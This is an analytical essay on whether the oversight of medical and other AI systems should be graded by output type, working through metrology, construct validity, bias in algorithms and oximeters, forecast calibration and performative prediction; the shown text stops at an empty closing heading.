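# Measurement, inference and recommendation: should the oversight of AI depend on the kind of output?

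## Three kinds of AI output and the argument for overseeing them differently

Some AI systems used in medicine, the courts, hiring and other fields measure a quantity, such as the width of a wound. Some infer a fact that nobody has observed, such as whether a patient has an infection, or a future event, such as a return to hospital. Others recommend what a person should do. Legislators, regulators and professional bodies have to decide how much testing, official review and human checking each system needs. One proposal is to require the least oversight for systems that measure, more for systems that infer and the most for systems that recommend.

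One patient's heart scan can illustrate all three kinds of output. Suppose a person with heart failure has an ultrasound scan, and software shows the cardiologist a measurement, an inference and a recommendation. The measurement is that the heart's main pumping chamber ejects 34% of the blood it holds with each beat. The inference is that the patient has an 18% chance of hospitalisation or death within a year. The recommendation is to refer the patient for an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. The patient, software and figures are hypothetical.

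Cardiologists call the 34% the ejection fraction, and it is just under the usual cut-off for a preventive defibrillator. For patients whose heart muscle has suffered from poor blood supply, the review *Cardiac implantable electronic devices in heart failure* gives the usual conditions for the device: an ejection fraction of 35% or less, symptoms that persist despite drug treatment, and a reasonable expectation of living more than a year in good functional condition. Doctors should also weigh frailty, other illnesses and the patient's own preferences. The European Society of Cardiology (2026), reporting a trial of the devices in people between 36% and 50%, noted that heart failure patients above 35% are not currently eligible, although the review allows exceptions for certain heart-muscle diseases. The 34% is therefore not enough on its own to justify recommending a defibrillator, but the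 recommendation could be dropped if the reading were 36%.

### Working definitions

A *measurement* reports the value of a defined quantity in something observed, using a procedure with a known error. The 34% is a measurement if someone has established how much the software's figure tends to differ from the true one. An *inference* estimates a present fact that nobody observed directly, such as whether narrowed arteries caused this patient's heart failure. A *prediction* is an inference about a future event, usually given as a probability, like the 18%. A *recommendation* favours one action over others for the person who receives it.

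Some software has an *action-taking function*, which carries out a step itself, with or without a person's approval. Software that booked the patient into the defibrillator clinic would have one. The defibrillator also has one, since it detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers a shock with no doctor in the room. As the defibrillator shows, a system can act without first recommending anything.

*Oversight burden* covers everything a developer or user must do before and during use: testing, official review, human checking, record-keeping and monitoring. Two systems can have equally heavy burdens made up of different duties. *Graded oversight* is the view that the burden should be lightest for measurement, heavier for inference and heaviest for recommendation.

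### The argument in premises

People who favour graded oversight seldom set the reasoning out in full. A fair reconstruction is:

1. One can tell measurements, inferences and recommendations apart by looking at the output.
2. Errors do more harm, or people catch them less often, as one moves from measurement to recommendation.
3. Oversight should follow that risk.

Therefore the oversight burden should rise with the type of output.

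Premise 1 is true only if two people who saw the output, but not the maker's description of it, would sort it into the same kind. Small changes in presentation also should not move it from one kind to another. Even the heart scan can be hard to sort. Suppose the software printed "34%: meets the ejection-fraction criterion for a defibrillator". Literally, this compares a number with a threshold, but most cardiologists would take it as a prompt to refer the patient.

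There is some evidence that people can sort medical AI consistently. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, assigned 1,482 listings of AI-enabled devices from the two countries' regulators to five functions: image and signal interpretation, decision support and prediction, treatment planning, measurement, and workflow. Two coders working separately agreed on 96.3% of the listings and settled the other 55 by discussion. But the coders relied on manufacturers' descriptions and stated primary uses, and did not examine outputs. The measurement category covers devices that produce a quantity "without a primary diagnostic or predictive claim", so a manufacturer could move a product into or out of it by changing the claim without changing the software. Each listing also received exactly one label, so a product that displayed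 all three lines about the heart patient would have been assigned to only one function.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies a similar gap in European device law. According to the paper, the distinction between "informing" a clinical decision and "driving" one depends on the maker's intended purpose, whereas an AI system's practical influence depends on what doctors do after seeing the output. Premise 1 therefore has decent support as a claim about declared uses, but much less as a claim about outputs, which is what the argument needs.

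Premise 2 runs together several quantities that can move independently. For any type of output, the expected harm is roughly

P(error) × P(nobody catches it, given an error) × harm of an uncaught error.

Graded oversight is justified only if the whole product, not just one factor, rises from measurement to recommendation. If a wrong recommendation did twice the harm of a wrong measurement, but doctors were half as likely to let it through, the two kinds of output would be equally risky at equal error rates. The premise also leaves out how often each kind of output is wrong.

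There is a reasonable case that the product does rise. A recommendation is the output closest to the act. A cardiologist who receives only the 34% still has to think about the patient's symptoms, prospects and wishes before acting, whereas advice to refer can replace that thinking. But recommendations inherit the errors of the measurements they are based on. If the true ejection fraction is 39%, the referral is probably wrong too, and the false 34% also goes into the patient's record, where other doctors may rely on it for other decisions. Advice to implant a device at least tends to prompt a discussion. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and automation researchers have tested experimentally whether people catch fewer errors in advice than in information.

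Premise 3 makes two assumptions, although it sounds close to a truism. The first is that added oversight lowers the risk. A mandatory human check that catches nothing adds to the burden without protecting anyone. The second is that output type tracks risk well enough for officials to use it as a proxy. Risk varies widely within each type. A wrong reading from a glucose sensor can lead a diabetic patient to take a dangerous dose of insulin, while a bad film recommendation wastes only an evening. Regulators who can see what is at stake in a particular use need a reason to consider output type as well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2026 to rank AI functions by both activity and consequence.

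Much of the policy writing that seems to favour graded oversight supports only the looser claim that different AI systems need different rules. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025), writing for two American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, argue that lawmakers should stop treating "AI" as a single category. They note that automated systems produce outputs as different as a suggested price and a recommended employment action. But they list output alongside audience, purpose and context, and want each rule to address a described harm. One can accept all of this and still deny that recommendations as a class deserve heavier duties than measurements.

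American device law also does not currently sort AI products into risk classes by kind of output. Rowe and colleagues found that 98.8% of the American listings fell into the same moderate-risk class, although those listings covered all five functions. In Australia the listings ranged from low to high risk. Risk class is only one part of the oversight burden, but the American figure makes it hard to claim that existing practice already grades oversight this way.

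### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of the three main sources comes from engineering. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing an action. The choice needs care, they wrote, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

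Researchers still use the model. The scoping review *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* applies it to checking which drugs a newly admitted patient takes. Gathering the medication history counts as acquisition, spotting discrepancies as analysis, and working out what to do about them as decision selection. Updating the medication list would be implementation. *Algorithms in the court* describes a survey of how fair people think a judicial decision is when a computer does more or less of each stage.

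The court study's scale also shows a weakness in any simple ranking from information up to action. At the lowest level of automated acquisition, the computer gathers material, displays it and offers to filter it. At the highest, it gathers, filters and prioritises data without displaying any information, so a judge has lost the means of checking before the computer has predicted or recommended anything. In this line of work, stage and degree of automation are separate dimensions, but graded oversight is based only on the stage.

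The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the billing codes that American doctors use to describe their services to insurers. Since January 2022, a CPT appendix has classified software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, who helped create the appendix, explain in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022) that it was meant to describe the machine's work relative to the physician's, because payment depends on the physician's time, skill, judgement and stress. They warn that complex AI output may increase the physician's work. The categories were therefore originally designed to describe how work is divided between physician and machine, not to rank software by danger.

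The AMA now gives them a wider role, saying in *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* that precise terms help physicians understand how much clinical oversight an algorithm needs. According to the same announcement, the panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the scheme, and applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the categories apart, especially assistive and augmentative. The panel rewrote the definitions in May 2026.

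The AMA's current *CPT Appendix S* defines assistive software as software that supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a parameter. A parameter is a quantitative or categorical output, such as a score or a class. Augmentative software derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input, and it must offer more than "adding, averaging, measuring, or otherwise reporting descriptive statistics". Autonomous software derives parameters and also generates its own clinical interpretation, at one of three levels. At Level I, it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician accepts or rejects. At Level II, the physician gets a reasonable chance to stop an impending action. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician steps in.

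Read strictly, this wording has no obvious place for a plain measurement. The 34% is a quantity derived from images, so it does not seem to be assistive, and if it is only a measurement, it is not augmentative either. It is still most likely augmentative, because a percentage differs in kind from moving pictures of a heart and doctors use it in managing patients. Frank and colleagues classed a comparable figure, an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries computed from a CT scan, as augmentative.

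Statements of probability have been just as hard to classify. AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gave a "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of what autonomous software might conclude, but the accompanying table listed a risk assessment from an electrocardiogram as assistive. The 2026 text allows "likelihood of" and "risk for" in assistive outputs and lists risk scores among augmentative ones. An 18% risk could therefore be assistive or augmentative, depending on what the software derives and how doctors use it. This is direct evidence against a strong reading of premise 1, because even after years of applications, specialists could not sort outputs by their wording alone.

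Rafi Salazar wrote *The Inference Line* (2026), the most recent of the three schemes, for entrepreneurs, healthcare leaders, regulators and policymakers. It sorts healthcare tools by whether their output constitutes a clinical inference. Category 1 is for tools whose output does not, such as note-taking software, scheduling and "descriptive" computer vision that tracks a patient's range of motion. Category 2 is for tools whose output does, and it has two parts. 2A tools inform a clinician who makes the final decision every time, while 2B tools carry out a clinical action within limits that a clinician has set, without approval for each step.

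Salazar's leading example shows that tools in the same category can be overseen very differently. In June 2026 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that adjusts patients' insulin doses between visits. In the same week Utah's medical licensing board was trying to suspend Doctronic, a physician-supervised prescription-renewal pilot that Salazar considers much more conservative. Both are Category 2 tools. The difference in treatment depended at least partly on who the regulator was and whether it had been warned, since the Utah board complained that the launch had "blindsided" it.

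The table classifies the three lines from the cardiologist's screen under each scheme. These classifications are interpretations, and the one for the 34% is the least certain in every row.

| Scheme | Where the first line falls | 34% ejected | 18% risk | Advice to refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Between acquiring information and analysing it | Analysis | Analysis | Decision selection |
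| AMA, 2026 wording | Between supplying data and deriving a parameter | Probably augmentative | Augmentative, if a risk score | Autonomous, Level I |
| Salazar | Between outputs that are not clinical inferences and outputs that are | Category 1, if purely descriptive | Category 2A | Category 2A |

None of these schemes separates all three kinds of output, as graded oversight requires. The engineering model separates advice from analysis but groups measurement with prediction, and the billing taxonomy probably does the same. Salazar separates measurement from inference but groups prediction with recommendation, so the next boundary comes only when software acts without sign-off. A regulator who adopted Salazar's first boundary would treat the 34% lightly, but one who adopted either of the other schemes would not. Salazar also discusses a cardiac imaging platform that is presented as exercising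 no clinical judgement but in practice does. This is a commercial case of the same dispute over whether a number computed from images of a heart is a description of the heart or a conclusion about it.

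## What makes an output a measurement

The dispute over the heart scan's 34% depends on what counts as measuring. Metrologists, who study measurement and maintain its standards, have agreed definitions of the main terms. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations, sets them out in its *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012).

### The metrologists' definition

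To measure, according to the JCGM, is to obtain by experiment one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. "Experiment" has a broad sense here and includes models and calculations, so software that computes a figure from images can qualify. The definition leaves out properties that have no size, such as whether a patient has an infection, however reliable the test for them is. A percentage can qualify, because the ratio of two quantities of the same kind is itself a quantity. The ejection fraction is such a ratio:

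ejection fraction = (volume at fullest − volume at emptiest) / volume at fullest

If the heart's main pumping chamber holds 150 ml of blood at its fullest and 99 ml at its emptiest, it ejects 51 ml with each beat, or 34% of the blood it held when full.

The *measurand* is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and an instrument may respond to something slightly different. The JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. In a room at 23 °C the rod is a little longer, so even a perfect ruler gives the wrong answer until someone corrects for the temperature. Under this definition, as *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* points out, the person measuring has to think clearly about what the quantity is and state it at the start of any publication of the result. For the heart scan, that would mean stating which chamber was measured, over how many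 beats, and what condition the patient was in, since the ejection fraction changes with heart rate and blood pressure.

Calibration, as the JCGM defines it, connects an instrument to a quantity in two steps. A technician first compares the instrument's readings with standards whose values and uncertainties are known, then uses that comparison to convert later readings into results. A result has *metrological traceability* if a documented, unbroken chain of such calibrations links it to a reference. A kitchen scale, for example, is calibrated with a metal weight, and a long series of comparisons links that weight to the physical constants that define the kilogram. The JCGM warns that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose.

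Every measurement also has an *uncertainty*, a number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. The JCGM allows this number to be a standard deviation, which is then called the standard uncertainty. A full result gives both the value and its uncertainty. According to the JCGM's entry on measurement results, the value alone is acceptable only when the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose. By that rule, "34%" could be a complete result for one use but not for another.

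The vocabulary is being revised, and uncertainty has been the hardest entry. The minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to redefine it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". The two working groups could not agree, so the draft fourth edition, which the committee sent to its members for a vote, keeps the older mathematical definition. One of the groups had also held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and afterwards wanted a terminology that metrologists and AI researchers could share.

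### The inference inside every reading

The philosopher Eran Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, separates an instrument's *indication*, such as the position of a pointer or the digits on a display, from the measurement *outcome*, which is a claim about the object. Getting from the indication to the outcome takes a chain of inferences, so on this account every measurement involves inference. Those inferences depend on a model of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings interact, and someone who models the process differently can draw a different outcome from the same indication.

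The ejection fraction fits the account well. An ultrasound probe records echoes, which the machine turns into moving pictures. A person or a program then usually traces the edge of the chamber in flat images and calculates its volume, assuming the chamber is roughly a stack of discs. If the tracing gives a volume of 94 ml instead of 99 ml when the chamber is emptiest, the ejection fraction comes out at 37% instead of 34%, which moves the patient across the usual cut-off for a defibrillator.

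Even an atomic clock depends on a prediction. The official second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore estimate how their clock would have ticked under ideal conditions, partly by varying the density of the atoms and extrapolating to zero density. Tal (2023) concludes in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that a clock's accuracy is a property of this inference. He sees the same structure in supervised machine learning, where training a model on examples with known answers serves as calibration, and developers then apply the learned relation to new cases.

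Tal distinguishes the two. A machine-learning model takes a representation, such as an image file, as its input, whereas a thermometer is in contact with the patient. He also notes that the model describes the data, not the measuring process. A metrologist can usually explain why a ruler is inaccurate on a hot day and correct for it, but a developer may discover that a model overestimates on images from one brand of scanner only by testing it on that brand.

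If measurement and inference differ in degree, the working definition of a measurement needs criteria other than the absence of inference. Three candidates are a defined measurand, a reference against which to check the result, and an established error. A body thermometer does well on all three. The ejection fraction is defined clearly enough, but it has no physical standard, so developers have to use cardiologists' readings or another type of scan as the reference. Software that is claimed to read emotions from a face does poorly on the first criterion, because its makers would have to say what quantity an emotion is.

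Observation is hard to use as a dividing line because it is unclear how much of it is enough. Meteorologists estimate past temperatures at places that had no thermometer by finding a simulation of the weather that fits readings taken nearby. Tal describes an argument by the philosopher Wendy Parker that some of these estimates belong on a spectrum with ordinary measurements. Parker thinks it is important that people understand a source's limits and uncertainties, whatever its type. That is a sensible position for a regulator too, but it weakens premise 1 of the argument for graded oversight, which held that one can tell the kinds of output apart by looking at them. An official can't tell from the characters "34%" whether anyone has checked the figure against a reference. She would need to read the validation file, and she would learn much more about the system's risk from that file than from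 the label "measurement".

### Measuring the wrong thing well

A figure can have a small, well-documented error and still measure the wrong quantity. Social scientists have worried about this for longer than software developers have, because they often want to measure things nobody can observe, such as intelligence or social class. They call the thing itself a *construct* and the procedure used to measure it an *operationalization*. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the two.

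One of their examples is Britain's Universal Credit system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the pay received within a month-long window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and would lose benefits as a result. The system recorded each payment correctly and got the sum right, and Human Rights Watch, which reported the problem, did not find a miscount. But the benefit rules were about monthly income, which is not the same as the sum of payments in a window.

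*Construct validity* is how well a procedure captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach split it into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises and tries to apply to search engines. Some concern whether the procedure is plausible and whether people have a coherent understanding of the construct. Others concern whether the result agrees with other measures of the same construct, and what else it might be picking up. The last concerns the consequences of using the measure. Validity comes in degrees and depends on context, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes in its account of the framework, so a certificate that software "measures" something would mean little without a stated use.

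Machine-learning developers can easily avoid these questions by describing a measurement problem as a prediction problem. Aid agencies want to know how poor a region is, but household surveys are expensive and often out of date. In *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, Blumenstock and colleagues (2015) trained a model on phone records in Rwanda to predict a wealth index. The index combined answers to eight survey questions, including whether the household had a refrigerator, a bicycle or electricity, and how many children lived there. If the task is to predict the index, a high correlation with it counts as success. Developers can then leave it to others to ask whether owning a bicycle is a good sign of not being poor, and whether the index is fit for deciding where aid should go. But an agency that receives a map of the predictions will still read it as a map of poverty.

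This may not be carelessness. Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, examines this kind of poverty prediction and rejects the common explanation that developers who equate a concept with its measure are merely naive. Whatever their reasons, the pattern is awkward for graded oversight, which assumes that developers will want to call their products measurements to get lighter oversight. In these cases, calling the output a prediction spares developers the work of showing that it reflects the intended measurand, because a prediction can pass its tests by matching whatever labels they chose.

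The best-known medical example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm had been trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large academic hospital.

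The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but it was not an equally good guide to illness. At the score above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. About $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

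More of the usual testing would not have found the fault, because the score did match the labels. The fault was exposed by asking what the score was for, which is the first question a metrologist would ask. The score was formally a prediction, but the hospital used it as a measure of how ill people were.

Tal argues that a subtler mismatch than the one between cost and illness remains even when the label is of the right kind. In the 1990s Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit. The network did well against the records, but a simpler program trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew asthmatics were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The records of deaths were correct, but doctors needed to know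 the risk each patient would face if all received the same care, and no hospital has records of that. Better labels cannot fix this entirely, so Tal wants developers to report accuracy against the quantity that decision makers care about and to include the gap between that quantity and the label in the uncertainty.

### Known error, but for whom?

A pulse oximeter's output has a much better claim to be called a measurement. The device clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and uses the proportions that get through to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Manufacturers calibrate it by comparing its readings with laboratory analyses of volunteers' blood taken at the same time. It therefore has a good reference as well as a clear measurand. But skin pigment also absorbs light, so a conversion from light to oxygen level that works for pale skin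 can give readings that are too high for dark skin.

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared hospital patients' oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, a reassuring range, with blood samples taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan, the blood samples showed oxygen saturation below 88%, a dangerous level, in 11.7% of the comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% of those for White patients. At a second set of hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used recorded race, not skin colour, so it does not measure the effect of pigment, but the difference is large enough to affect who gets oxygen.

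The devices had passed their accuracy tests. Under guidance from 2013, the FDA asked makers of ordinary finger-clip oximeters to keep the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight, to 3 percentage points or less. They could test as few as ten volunteers, of whom two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. An average over such a group can hide a great deal. Suppose 85% of the readings come from people with lighter skin and have an error of 2 points, while the other 15% have an error of 5. The combined figure is

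√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 5²) ≈ 2.7 points,

which passes. The error is known for the group of volunteers and badly wrong for some of the people in it.

The FDA warned doctors and patients about the problem in February 2021. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that would raise the recommended number of volunteers to at least 150 and have manufacturers assess skin tone on a standard scale, to compare performance across the range. The guidance would mean heavier testing for a device that doesn't recommend or diagnose anything. These duties respond to evidence about whose readings were wrong, and the label "measurement" would probably not have helped anyone foresee them.

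### How well AI reads the ejection fraction

An unusually good trial has tested AI readings of the ejection fraction. Normally a sonographer, the technician who takes the scan, makes a first estimate and a cardiologist reviews it. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,495 scans to a first estimate by either a sonographer or an AI system. The cardiologists did not know which had made the estimate. When asked to guess, they were right about a third of the time and often said they could not tell. They changed the estimate by more than 5 percentage points for 16.8% of scans in the AI group and 27.2% in the sonographer group.

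That is good evidence that cardiologists found the AI's first estimate at least as acceptable as a sonographer's, but weaker evidence that the estimate was accurate. The cardiologists saw the first estimate before settling on their own figure, which may have pulled them towards it, although this would have happened in both groups. The researchers also compared the final figures with a cardiologist's earlier reading of the same scan. The two differed by an average of 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the sonographer group. So even in the AI group, where the difference was smaller, two expert assessments of the same heart were typically several points apart, and the software is trained to reproduce expert assessments.

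The size of the error also depends on where the scans come from. *Video-based AI for beat-to-beat assessment of cardiac function* (Ouyang et al., 2020) reported an average error of 4.1 points on scans from the hospital system that supplied the training data and 6.0 on scans from another. A newer system, described in *Complete AI-Enabled Echocardiography Interpretation With Multitask Deep Learning* (Holste et al., 2025), did better on outside scans, with an average error of 4.5 points, compared with 4.2 on Yale's own. All these figures treat human readings as the truth, so part of the measured error comes from the human readers. Two models with the same average error can also disagree about a particular patient, which would be a serious defect in a pair of thermometers.

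By the three candidate marks, these systems are moderately good measuring instruments. The quantity is defined and the error has been studied, but the reference is not fully reliable. Calling the output a measurement seems fair as long as the error is reported with it.

### When the reading is close to a cut-off

An average error of 4.2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 if the errors follow a bell curve. Take the hypothetical patient with a reading of 34% and suppose the software has a standard error of 5 points and no consistent tendency to read high or low. Suppose also a *flat prior*, meaning that before the scan no true value was more plausible than any other. The chance that the true ejection fraction is above the 35% cut-off is then

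P(true value > 35) = P(Z > (35 − 34) / 5) = P(Z > 0.2) ≈ 42%,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The reading puts the patient on the eligible side, and there are roughly two chances in five that she belongs on the other. With a reading of 25% the chance would be only about 2%, and the same software would be quite good enough.

Repeating the scan a few times helps only a little. Averaging four readings with independent errors halves the standard error to 2.5 points, but the chance falls only to 34%. Getting it down to 5% would take 68 readings. If the software always reads this patient's heart a little low, repeating the scan won't reveal the error at all. A better instrument or a different kind of scan would help more.

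The result also depends on the flat prior. Suppose the software screens a population whose true ejection fractions average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Values in the low thirties are rare in this population, so a reading of 34% is more likely to be too low than too high. The best estimate becomes 37%, and the chance that the true value is above the cut-off rises to about 69%, which means the same reading from the same instrument probably puts the patient on the wrong side of the cut-off.

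A screen that displays "34%" shows none of this. Under the JCGM's rule, whether the uncertainty can be left out depends on the purpose. A few points hardly matter for a patient at 60%, but they are decisive for a patient at 34% whose doctor is considering a defibrillator. A cardiologist may well know this and order another test, but thresholds are also used where nobody exercises much judgement. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, uses 35% in its rules on paying for preventive defibrillators, and a reviewer checking a claim is likely to look at the number on the report. There, a measurement reported without its uncertainty determines the action about as firmly as a recommendation would. Similar arithmetic applies to other readings that people compare with a threshold, such as blood pressure from a wristband.

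### An exception for simple instruments

American judges have been considering an exception for measurements in the rules of evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party that offers a machine's output without an expert might avoid that test. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it, but it exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments".

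According to the drafting committee's note, the exemption is meant to spare courts pointless arguments over instruments people rely on in everyday life, such as thermometers and electronic scales. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department opposed. The comment period ran from August 2025 to 16 February 2026. One objection to the whole rule is that it could encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert whom the other side can cross-examine. Such a proposal takes effect only if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress does not intervene.

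The exemption is sensibly narrower than one for measurements in general, since it would be odd to exempt the ejection-fraction software because its output is a percentage. But simplicity is an imperfect proxy for known error. A judge could easily class a fingertip oximeter with the thermometer, because it is cheap, battery-powered and common in homes. An atomic clock is complex, yet physicists know its error better than that of almost any other instrument.

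## What makes an output an inference or a prediction

A second scan on the same day would partly check the hypothetical heart patient's 34%, but not her 18% chance of hospitalisation or death within a year, because nobody yet knows what will happen to her. Machine-learning developers often use "prediction" for estimates of both hidden present facts and future events, but the two go wrong in different ways and need different tests.

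### Hidden facts and future events

Suppose software analyses a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and estimates a 70% chance of cancer. She either has cancer or she doesn't, and a pathologist can check within days by examining a tissue sample. If the software was wrong, her doctors will usually find out soon enough to act on it.

Negative results take longer to check, because doctors rarely take tissue samples from women who seem healthy. Software might screen 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, and flag 50, including eight of the ten. If only the flagged women have biopsies, the hospital's records will show eight cancers and a detection rate of 100%. The true rate is 80%, but the hospital will learn this only when the other two women develop symptoms or return for their next screening. Some hidden facts have no decisive test. To check software that detects depression, for example,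 researchers have to compare its output with a questionnaire or a clinician's judgement, either of which can be wrong.

A forecast takes at least as long to check as the period it covers. Developers can check a forecast of 30-day readmission after a month, but they need ten years to check a forecast of ten-year heart attack risk. By then, doctors may treat heart disease differently and the developer has probably replaced the model.

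One patient's outcome also says very little about a forecast. If the heart patient stays well for a year, that doesn't refute the 18%, since most people with that forecast should stay well. Researchers have to follow a group. With n patients, the observed rate will fall within about

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / n)

of a true rate of 18% in 95% of such groups. For 100 patients that is 7.5 percentage points either way, so an observed rate of 11% or 25% would be unremarkable. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,400 patients, each followed for a year.

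An output can also be both an inference about a hidden fact and a prediction of a future event. Software that forecasts whether a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer in the next year will partly be detecting tumours she already has. Its output would look the same whether it was mostly detecting existing tumours or mostly predicting new ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

A set of probabilities is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. Among all patients with a 20% forecast of readmission, for example, about 20% should return to hospital. In symbols,

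P(event | forecast = p) = p

for every probability p that the model gives. This is a different sense of the word from calibrating an instrument.

*Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate people who will have the event from people who won't. Researchers usually report it as the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned to hospital had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

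A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In the table, three invented models forecast readmission for the same 100 patients. Twenty of the patients are frail, and 12 of them are readmitted, as are eight of the other 80.

| | 20 frail patients | 80 other patients | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who returned | 60% | 10% | | |
| Model A's forecast | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.50 |
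| Model B's forecast | 95% | 70% | No | 0.75 |
| Model C's forecast | 60% | 10% | Yes | 0.75 |

Model A is calibrated because 20 of the 100 patients do return, but it does not help decide who needs a nurse's visit. Model B ranks the patients exactly as Model C does but greatly overstates everyone's risk. A hospital with only 20 visits to offer could still use Model B, since the hospital needs only the ranking, but a doctor could not use it to tell a patient her chances. Model B is easy to correct by replacing 95% with 60% and 70% with 10%. Relabelling would not make Model A useful for choosing patients, because it gives them all the same risk.

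Models A and C also show how a probability differs from a measurement. They give the same frail patient a 20% and a 60% chance of readmission, and both models are calibrated. Two measurements of the same quantity could not differ that much and both be right. A person's probability is based on a group they belong to, and the two models use different groups. A regulator can ask the maker of a measuring device how far its readings tend to be from the true value, but there may therefore be no comparable figure for one patient's 18%. She can instead ask how the model performs across many patients, and whether it stays calibrated, for example, for older people or at a different hospital.

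### Forecasts that change what they forecast

All these tests are harder to interpret if the forecast affects the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a forecast about people may lead them, or others, to act differently.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this ruled out economic forecasting. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that affected the outcome. Three later scholars replied that one can in principle find a forecast equal to the outcome it causes, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge when they hear of delays there, so that

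actual delay = 40 − 0.6 × forecast delay,

in minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes keeps so many drivers away that the delay is only 16. A forecast of 25 minutes produces a delay of exactly 25.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* to machine learning in 2020. Developers normally train a model as if its data came from a fixed population. If the model's forecasts change how people behave, the population depends on the model. Writing θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the population that results from using it, the model's average error is its *performative risk*:

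PR(θ) = E[loss(θ; z)], with each case z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining the model on new data changes its forecasts, and the new forecasts change the population again. The process settles if retraining on data the model helped to produce no longer changes the model.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as one cause of the outcome, alongside the person's own characteristics. It gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in saying that a model's predictions are performative, meaning that they affect the outcome, whenever they concern people. But doctors usually do act on forecasts, and as the paper says, the aim is often to prevent the predicted outcome.

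Preventive action can make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose each patient in a group has a 40% chance of readmission, a nurse's visit would halve it, and the hospital sends a nurse to anyone with a forecast of 30% or more. If the group's forecast is 30% or more, nurses visit and only 20% are readmitted. If it is lower, nobody visits and 40% are readmitted, so no single forecast for the group can be correct.

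In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can nevertheless always be forecast accurately, if accuracy is judged over many cases. The hospital's forecaster could give half of the patients 29.9% and the other half 30.1%. Every forecast would round to 30%, and 30% of the patients would return. But half of the patients would have missed a useful visit to make the forecasts accurate. Perdomo also concludes that accurate predictions of social events are often undesirable.

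### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

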